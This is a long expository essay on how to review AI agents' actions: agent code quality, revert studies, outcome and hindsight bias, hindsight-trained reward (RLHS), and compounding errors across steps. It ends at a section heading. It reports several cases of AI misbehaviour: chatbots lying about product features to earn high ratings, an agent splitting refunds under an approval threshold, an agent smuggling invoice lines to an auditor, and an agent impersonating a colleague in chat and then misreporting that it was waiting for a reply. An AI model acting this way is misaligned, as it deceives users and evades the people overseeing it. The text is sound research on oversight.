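Inherited faults can build up over longer sequences. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extend real projects through a series of dependent tasks. The best score was 38%, compared with more than 80% on isolated tasks. Agents added features at a steady rate but failed to keep the old ones working. Part of the drop may reflect harder tasks, because each task was run only from the agent's own earlier code.

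### Code that passes its tests and still causes trouble

An earlier experiment, CodeThread, casts doubt on SWE-Maintain's suggestion that an agent's code poses little further risk to a reviewer who runs good tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they emptied some of the program's functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's tests for existing behaviour and had not already solved the benchmark's task. The same model then attempted that task twice, once on its own version and once on the original human version.

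Testing four models on four benchmarks gave sixteen comparisons. Success was lower on the agent's code in twelve of them, by up to 13.1 points, and equal or higher in the other four. Some comparisons used very few tasks. FeatBench contributed only 16, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 6.2 points came from one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points came from two.

The results vary less when the tasks are pooled across benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each scored about 6 points lower on their own code than on human code, GLM 4.7 scored nearly 10 points lower, and GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks on both. The average drop was about 5.5 points, almost the same as in SWE-Maintain, but here all the starting code had passed its tests.

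Patel's team looked for the cause in 405 cases where only one of the two versions led to success. They applied four standard measures of maintainability to the starting code, including length and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), but none helped predict which version would succeed. The clearest sign in the code was a change in how the program checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

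A missing error message is also a hidden effect, because it is already in the code at the time of the review and a test that gives the function bad input will reveal it. CodeThread's starting code had passed the project's existing tests, a weaker standard than passing every test a careful reviewer could write. But these differences explain only part of the loss. A language model that traced the failures linked 20.6% of those it examined to the changed checks or error handling. Most of the rest have no known cause, and some may be true future effects.

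The two studies used different tasks, tests and models, so we can't tell from their results why only one of them found a disadvantage in code that had passed. SWE-Maintain used newer models, and its tests targeted the behaviour the agent had just been asked to produce. Both differences would favour its more reassuring result. For a reviewer, a passing result is only about as reliable as the tests behind it, and line or branch coverage doesn't make up for weak tests.

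### What happens to code after people accept it

Field studies, unlike experiments with replayed tasks, can show what happens in projects where people read, complain about and repair the code. The most common measure is the revert, in which developers remove an accepted change.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 accepted changes in public projects for 90 days each. Developers reverted 11.5% of the changes made by people, 6.1% of those made by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those made by Cognition's agent Devin. The revert rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025. People chose which tasks to give them, so Codex may have had easier work.

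The measure is also rough. Kraishan looked at the most-changed file in each change and searched the messages on later edits for signs of a revert. This method could count a revert of somebody else's edit to the same file. Kraishan points out that it also misses cases where a developer silently rewrites bad code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Developers' proposed changes rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that were reverts did not rise, and fell slightly across the company.

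Meanwhile, the share of the company's changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts did not increase. This might mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that fewer people were reading the code closely enough to find a reason to revert it.

The growth in bug fixes gives some support to the second reading. After allowing for differences between developers, He's team estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a large increase in new faults. The team concludes that quality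 did not drop suddenly, but acknowledges that their measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

A low revert rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because people revert a change only if they notice the fault while the change is still easy to remove. If the fault appears after colleagues have built on the change, they will usually patch around it, and the revert rate stays the same. The revert rate is therefore a better measure of quick faults like the checkout crash than of slow ones, which reviewers have most reason to fear.

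A low number of later edits to a file is just as ambiguous. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many edits. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of all later edits to the agents' files, against 16.8% for the human files. The agents' code may have been good, but as Sawada's team warns, developers may also avoid files they find hard to understand, and some of the files may hardly be used.

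### Judging a change before its effects show

The maintainers who run a software project can't wait 90 days before deciding whether to merge a change (accept it into the program). They decide after reading it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how far such decisions can differ from test results. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they had arrived in the normal way. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what agents can do.

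The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing who had written each change, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

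The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes involve both hidden and delayed effects. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and an expert reader found these hidden effects after the tests had missed them. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer who rejects a change for that reason is partly predicting that it will make extra work for somebody later.

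Nobody knows how accurate those forecasts were, because nobody merged the rejected changes and watched what happened. One reason for doubt is that the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human changes, which the projects had accepted and kept, though they may have regretted some of them. Another is that neither Pan's team nor Patel's found that the usual measures of code quality predicted trouble for the next agent. But maintainers may notice things that those measures miss, and they also have to consider the people who will read the code.

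METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents in its study had one attempt each and couldn't respond to criticism, whereas human contributors normally can. FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition launched in June 2026, applies a similar standard to newer models by grading them on whether a maintainer would merge their work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests that the agent can't see with criteria written by maintainers, including whether the change keeps existing behaviour intact and follows the project's conventions.

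At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only about 13% on the hardest tasks, according to Latent Space. Scores above 50% were common on SWE-bench-style benchmarks at the time.

FrontierCode makes the maintainers' judgment more consistent by having them write down their criteria in advance, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are right. To test that, somebody would have to merge a sample of changes the maintainers liked and a sample they didn't, then compare the two a year later.

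### PolitiFact's delayed verdicts

Fact-checkers at PolitiFact routinely return to campaign promises to update their ratings. PolitiFact's *The Obameter* covered 533 of Barack Obama's promises over eight years. PolitiFact marks a promise Not Yet Rated, In the Works or Stalled until there is a final result, then rates it Promise Kept, Promise Broken or Compromise. Compromise means the result fell well short of the promise but still achieved something significant.

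PolitiFact relies heavily on interim labels for promises that are not yet settled. A year into Joe Biden's presidency, it had 70 of his 99 promises under In the Works or Stalled. It is following 75 promises for Donald Trump's second term. In February 2025, it had rated one of them broken, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* now shows 15 kept, 3 compromises and 7 broken, with 50 still open.

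An action reviewer could borrow these labels. The shop might mark a refund "paid, dispute period still open" and record the outcome when the period ends. The label would keep anyone from counting the refund as a success too early, and the eventual outcome could help train a reviewing model, though training on hindsight has its own problems. But the shop has to choose the closing date itself, because the effects of an action don't end on a known day the way a presidency does. Badly designed software, for example, can cause its first serious problem after five years.

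PolitiFact rates promises by outcome and ignores intentions and effort. If Congress blocks a pledge, PolitiFact rates it broken, even if the president fought hard for it. PolitiFact adopted this rule after concluding that it could not judge whether a politician had meant to keep a promise or tried hard enough. The rule is clear and easy to apply, and readers can check the result.

However, the rating doesn't distinguish a president who narrowly loses a vote in Congress from one who never sent a bill. A president whose promise comes true through luck presumably gets full credit. The rating also doesn't cover the consequences of keeping a promise. Jacobson (2025), in *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump's promises*, cites independent estimates that Trump's proposed tariffs would cost a typical family $2,000 to $4,000 a year. If he imposes the tariffs as promised, the promise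 counts as kept, whatever they cost. "Outcome" here means only that the promised thing happened, which is narrower than an outcome judgment on an agent's action.

PolitiFact's reason for ignoring effort is also weaker for agents. Nobody can look up how hard a president tried, but a reviewer can check the trajectory to see whether the agent opened the tracking record before it paid.

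## How knowing the outcome helps and distorts judgment

A shop that wants to know whether its agent pays sensible refunds could wait a few weeks, then grade the agent on which customers ordered again and which also disputed the charge with their banks. There is good reason to wait, because people who judge too early may be judging a promised result rather than an actual one. But knowing how a decision turned out also changes how people judge the decision itself, often without their noticing.

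### Early ratings can reward false hopes

One reason to wait for the outcome before judging advice comes from how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the ones they rate highly. Raters usually respond right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice, so their ratings depend partly on what they expect to happen. The chatbot has just influenced those expectations.

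*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. She sees three options without their features, while the chatbot sees everything. She asks questions, buys something or leaves, and rates the service. The researchers scored the result separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

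The researchers define two values for such a conversation. Both are averages of U, the customer's utility, over the possible states of the world:

- Foresight value = E[U], using the probabilities the customer believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight value = E[U], using the probabilities of a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes and need not have read the conversation.

The customer's beliefs determine what she buys in both cases, but only the foresight value also depends on them to rate the purchase. Suppose that none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves and both values are 0. If it falsely tells her that the cheapest set has 8K, she buys that set, 90% sure that it does. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is higher than for the honest answer, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set lacks 8K.

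In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulated consequence before giving a rating, so no real purchase is needed. In the main experiments, a larger language model played the customer, predicted the outcome and gave the rating. When Llama-2-7B, a small model, was trained on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training the same model on ratings given after the simulated outcome led to a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

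The team then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the people talked to each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 64% | 23% |

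The top row is the strongest evidence for waiting to judge until the outcome is known. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. Both models are old and small, and a current one would probably not lie so crudely about a television, but the reward for raising false hopes doesn't depend on the model's size.

The experiment covers an easy kind of delay. Whether the television had 8K resolution was a hidden effect, but it was already recorded in the product table. To predict whether a refunded customer will later phone her bank, a world model would have to forecast a future effect, and could be wrong. Liang's team found that the method tolerates some error. When the small assistant model also served as the world model, utility was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18. Some training methods instead reward an agent only for what a reviewer approves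 in advance.

Seeing the result also doesn't show a rater what the alternatives would have brought. In one failure the team describes, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, trained with hindsight, told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 one and got her racks, so a rater who saw only that purchase had no reason to object. On the researchers' scale, the purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81.

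There is also the question of how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see only the first N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes each later step count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but only 0.05 after fifty. The guarantee depends on the discounting, however. If an agent deletes records that nobody needs for years, a sum like this hardly counts the loss.

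### Scoring single actions after the run

Liang's raters judged a whole conversation. A reviewer of an agent run often has to decide which of the agent's many actions deserve credit, and knowing what happened next can help with that too.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used decision models, which choose from a list of options or return a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. They mainly used JEV, a commercial model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "take" and "heat". When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed 42.9% of the tasks. It completed 70.8% of tasks that involved putting away two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in place.

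JEV had trouble mostly because the final step of the task distracted it. When the agent stood at the destination holding an object that wasn't ready, JEV gave only 14.6% of its probability to actions that would prepare the object. That rose to 77.6% when the researchers shortened the task, for example from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug".

They then used JEV to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The small model attempted each task eight times. Ordinary training with outcome rewards gives every action in an attempt credit according to how the attempt ended. Liu's team added a term for the individual action:

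credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × (s − s̄)

Here s is JEV's score for the action and s̄ is its average score over all the actions in the eight attempts. With outcome rewards alone, the small model completed 72.8% of the tasks. With JEV's scores, the result depended on what JEV saw and what the researchers asked it:

| What JEV saw | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did this action help?" |
|---|---|---|
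| The run up to the action | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The whole run | 69.3% | 82.9% |

Seeing the rest of the run added 4.6 points with one question and cost 9.7 points with the other. One run in which the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet helps to explain why. The agent put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. These are some of JEV's scores when asked whether each action helped:

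| Action | Score from the run so far | Score from the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Takes it out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Puts the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Without the later steps, JEV made the same mistake as a judge that it had made as an actor, giving a high score to putting the mug away and low scores to going to heat it. Seeing the later steps largely corrected this. But if a judge who has seen the whole run is asked after each action whether the task will succeed, the answer is always yes, even for the first action, because the mug did end up hot and in the cabinet. The answers then only repeat the outcome, which the training already used. Across 462 recorded runs, JEV's answers to this question averaged 0.63 for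 actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that did nothing. When JEV was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

The better question also included a warning that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress" and that later success doesn't make a detour useful. This warning may account for some of the improvement, but JEV still gave the premature trip to the cabinet a higher score than the necessary trip to the microwave.

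Judging whether an action helped is also different from judging whether it was sensible. An agent that looks for a mug in the most likely cupboard has chosen well, but if the cupboard is empty, the agent may get little credit for progress.

Asking the wrong question did not always do damage. In WebShop, a simulated online store, training with outcome rewards alone led to 56.8% success. JEV's scores based on the whole run raised this to 68.3% with the question about success and 71.4% with the question about helping. The researchers took the results for outcome rewards from another team's paper. They tested each trained model three times on the same tasks, which doesn't measure how much results would vary if the training were repeated. No run lasted more than 30 actions, and everything that mattered happened before it ended. Liu and colleagues consider judges that use the whole run less suitable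 for live review, where the later steps haven't happened yet.

### The same decision with a different ending

The argument against waiting for the outcome before judging a decision is that people credit or blame the decision for luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people everything the decision-maker knew and varying only the outcome.

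In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

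The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

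A later experiment shows how outcome bias can lead people to trust the wrong person. Students imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, with each getting $20 for a red card. The partner first chose a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card from the mystery deck than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the deck has a high share of red cards. The partner who lost therefore made the better second choice. Yet among students whose partner won, 13 became more willing to let the partner decide again and 1 became less willing. Among those whose partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

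The original samples were small, but when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, outcomes again affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The doctors didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings calling the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 when it was changed to temporary. Because the researchers had invented the second outcome in each pair, any doctor who took a worse injury as a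 sign of a lapse missing from the case summary was mistaken.

These doctors are more like reviewers of agent runs than Baron and Hershey's students are. They were experts who read a written record and relied on their own sense of reasonable practice instead of a fixed list of criteria. A reviewer who reads a trajectory after hearing that the customer collected twice may well find the agent's checks inadequate, but would have passed the same checks if the customer had ordered again.

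### Seeing the result as predictable

Hindsight bias is a related error, in which people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was. It can lead reviewers to blame an agent unfairly even when they try to judge only what the agent could have known.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, is the classic demonstration that knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely in retrospect. Students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% and a Gurkha victory at 21.3%. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at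 38.4%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, he told 80 students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. A third group guessed how students who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A reviewer who asks what an agent should have expected has a similar task.

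The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, against 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In a trajectory of several hundred steps, a judge who knows the run failed will probably see a few lines as obvious warnings and overlook similar lines in runs that ended well.

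Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures, one of them from 2025. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment most relevant to reviewers, in which people try to ignore the outcome. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence for outcome bias is firmer.

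### Answering for the process or for the result

If reviewers judge results unfairly, an organisation could instead hold people responsible for how they make decisions. Researchers call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) starts its definition with who must answer to whom for what.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that governments ask intelligence analysts to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed threats. An agency criticised for one kind of error may start making more of the other. Tetlock and Mellers would still use results to judge analysts, but they want measures of accuracy that political opponents can both accept, which means scoring many forecasts instead of holding an inquiry into one.

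Holding people accountable for their decisions doesn't reliably improve those decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research and asked when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock later described, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a line of experiments that emphasizes the benefits of process accountability, but they also found blind spots in it. In experiments from the 2017 doctoral dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random tasks and sometimes made them worse.

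Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them, two errors people make when conditions keep changing. An agent in the shop could make either error. If graded only on procedure, it might open the tracking record every time because graders look for that, and then ignore what the record contains. If graded only on results, it might exceed its refund limit whenever that keeps customers happy. The comparison with people is loose, since an agent in use may never learn what its reviewers thought. It applies better to training, where the grades change what the agent does next.

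### When the result should change the verdict

Baron and Hershey don't argue that reviewers should always disregard results. A result can properly affect a process judgment if it reveals something about what the decision-maker knew or did. Suppose that the shop's reviewer can't see the trajectory, but knows that the agent skips the tracking record in 10% of cases. After a bad result, the probability that the agent skipped it is

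P(skipped | result) = P(result | skipped) × P(skipped) / P(result)

If the shop learns that the refunded parcel had arrived on time, the probability that the agent didn't read the record rises from 10% to nearly 100%, because an agent that had read it is very unlikely to have paid. If the shop learns instead that the customer collected twice, the probability stays at 10%, assuming customers do this equally often whether or not the agent read the record. The shop loses $80 in both cases, but only the first is evidence that the agent was careless.

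A reviewer who has the trajectory can check whether the agent opened the record. This makes agent runs easier to review than medical decisions, because the trajectory contains everything the tools returned, while a doctor's notes leave out much of what the doctor saw. The more complete the trajectory, the less a reviewer needs the result to work out what happened. The result may still reveal a hidden effect that neither the agent nor the reviewer thought to test for. The reviewer can then ask whether the agent's tools would have found it, bearing in mind that explaining a failure afterwards is easier than preventing it.

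People can also use results to correct the probabilities behind their next decision. In a later note on his work, *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff distinguishes the bias from the learning that can come from knowing what happened. The shop learns little from one double payment, but it can estimate how often they happen from a thousand refunds. With the figures from the earlier example, refunding a late parcel is worth $30 more than doing nothing, and each double payment costs another $80, so refunding is better as long as fewer than 37.5% of refunded customers collect twice. If the true rate turned out to be 40%, the shop should change its policy, but it would have no reason to mark down an agent that had relied on the best figures available.

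Luck is also less of a problem in training, because lucky and unlucky endings largely cancel out over thousands of attempts. Outcome rewards can therefore work reasonably well even though each one is a poor guide to a single decision. Rare disasters are an exception. If an action causes a serious accident once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will include an accident. In the other groups, the action looks safe, and outcome rewards may even favour it if it saves a step.

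For reviews of single runs, the simplest protection is to keep the result from the reviewer. A commentary on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, recommends this for diagnostic errors. It advises having an independent panel assess the process using a set structure, without knowing how the patient fared. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests why asking reviewers to disregard the result is not enough.

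Hiding the result permanently would discard useful information, so a reviewer could work in two passes. In the first, they see the trajectory up to the decision and record a process judgment. In the second, they learn the result, record an outcome judgment, and note any fact the agent could have found but didn't. They may revise the first judgment only by citing such a fact. This should be easier if the reviewer is a model, because the shop can give it a shortened trajectory and then start afresh with the full one, whereas a person can't forget the result. The sample should also include runs that ended well. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that succeeded, so careless successes tend to escape review.

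### Later evidence about past events

A fact-checker who uses later evidence to settle a claim about the past doesn't need these precautions, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on what anyone knew at the time. If the claim is that a parcel arrived on 12 March, a courier's record found in June is as useful as one found the next day. Likewise, the three extra days PolitiFact had could only help it check the story about DMX's vaccination.

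Hindsight becomes a problem for fact-checkers when they judge the speaker. PolitiFact rates statements by the information available at the time, so its editors have to work out what was known then. An editor who now knows that a statement was false may overestimate how obvious this was, as Fischhoff's students did, and conclude that the speaker should have known better. The editor can still publish a useful rating of the claim without that conclusion. But for a reviewer deciding whether to trust an agent with the next refund, what the agent should have known is a large part of what has to be judged.

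## Why approving every step does not settle the whole sequence

Fact-checkers usually pick out and rate separate claims in a long speech rather than rating the whole speech, and let readers judge from the ratings how accurate the speaker was. Suppose a customer writes that her parcel arrived nine days late, that the box was torn and that the courier was rude. Each claim is true or false regardless of the other two. Three checkers could take one each, in any order, and the accuracy of the letter would be their three ratings combined.

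Checking claims separately and counting the errors works only if the truth of one claim doesn't affect the truth of another. Texts don't always meet this condition exactly. If a customer writes that her delivery came nine days late and also misstates the promised delivery date, "nine days late" is probably wrong too, and counting both errors penalises her twice for one mistake. An agent's actions break the condition more seriously, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

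### What the other steps do to a refund

An agent handling a complaint is careful if it opens the tracking record before paying the refund, and careless if it opens it afterwards. A list of approved actions would contain the same two items either way.

The right amount to pay can also depend on which order the agent handles first. Suppose the shop pays each customer at most $100 a year in compensation, and this customer has two late orders, worth $80 and $60. An agent that starts with the larger order pays $80 and then $20, while one that starts with the smaller pays $60 and then $40. The total is the same, but if the shop's policy applies the limit in order of delivery, only one of these splits is correct.

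Actions also interact. Suppose that, with the earlier figures and a loss of $200 for each customer who leaves, adding the $20 voucher to the $80 refund persuades nobody else to stay.

| What the agent gives | Customers who leave | Expected loss | Gain over giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | $120 | – |
| Voucher | 30% | $80 | $40 |
| Refund | 5% | $90 | $30 |
| Both | 5% | $110 | $10 |

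A reviewer who compared each gift with giving nothing would approve both and expect a gain of $70. The shop gains only $10 from giving both, because once the customer has her voucher, the refund leaves the shop $30 worse off. The formula for a process judgment therefore includes the history of the run.

Finally, steps that each stay within a limit can together exceed it. If the agent needs a manager's approval for refunds above $50, it can issue two $40 refunds without approval and pay out $80. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Every reallocation passes its own check, but the reserved service doesn't recover within the required time. *SciTrace* (2026) looked at simulated scientific work in which a monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged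 the whole run unsafe. A checker that examined the sequence of calls caught 78.8% of these runs. The exact figure deserves some caution because it relies on GPT-4o's judgment of which runs were unsafe.

People miss such combinations too, especially when an approval prompt shows only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. The agent copies individual invoice lines into a file and later asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the file contains the invoice lines the agent copied several steps earlier.

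In one study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions would have broken the user's instructions, and in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer could tell only from earlier steps. Volunteers who saw a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden ones. Those who also saw the user's instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of the run approved 32.5%. A third display used the same facts but stated the combined effect in one place, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice lines, and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2%.

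The difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more). The drop from 55.0% to 32.5% is larger, but the log may not explain all of it, because the volunteers received the user's instructions at the same time. With the best display, people still approved about a quarter of the actions they should have refused.

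### Fifty steps that are each 99% likely to be right

If errors are independent and each step has probability p of being right, then n steps are all right with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps at 99%, this is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. For a 99% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error, each step would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

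By the same arithmetic, a fact-checker who rates 50 claims with 99% accuracy has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. The other ratings are still good, and the wrong one can be corrected. But an agent that gets one step in 50 wrong may fail the whole task. A reviewer who is 99% sure of each action in a run should therefore be much less sure of the run as a whole.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two assumptions behind this formula. Every step is equally likely to succeed whatever came before it, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds in general, because some errors lead to more errors and agents correct some of their mistakes.

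Sinha's team tested the first assumption with a simple task. A model received a list of words with a number for each. On each turn it was given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy fell in later turns even though the researchers scored each addition separately, so that a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't count against later ones.

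To find out why, they gave the models invented histories of their own past work, with different shares of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. Current agents mostly use such models, so this particular way for errors to spread is probably less important now.

A false belief can carry an error through a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting for a reply is reasonable, so a reviewer who looked at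 any one of those turns alone would probably have approved it.

Wang's team also had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In runs from the main collection, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Agents often retried or made a new plan, but they never completely removed the original mistake.

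These runs can't show how often agents repair their errors, because the sample contains only failures, but it does include some signs of repair. In 11 runs, the model placed the fault later than human labellers had. The researchers checked these runs by hand and found that in most of them the labelled step was a real error, but the agents had later corrected it and a different error had caused the failure.

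A reviewer would benefit from knowing whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a run goes on. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk is constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls.

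*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 10% chance of failing at each step of the others. Across all its runs, the risk at the first step is 5%. By the 21st step, most runs on the tasks it can fail have ended, and the risk among the remaining runs is about 1%. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its risk per step on each task stays constant.

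Repeated runs of the same tasks can help because they show how much difficulty varies between tasks. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model, though the analysis depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. The 60% figure shows how quickly small risks add up, but an operator who wants to know how often an agent finishes a 50-step task should measure that rate.

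### Finding the step that mattered

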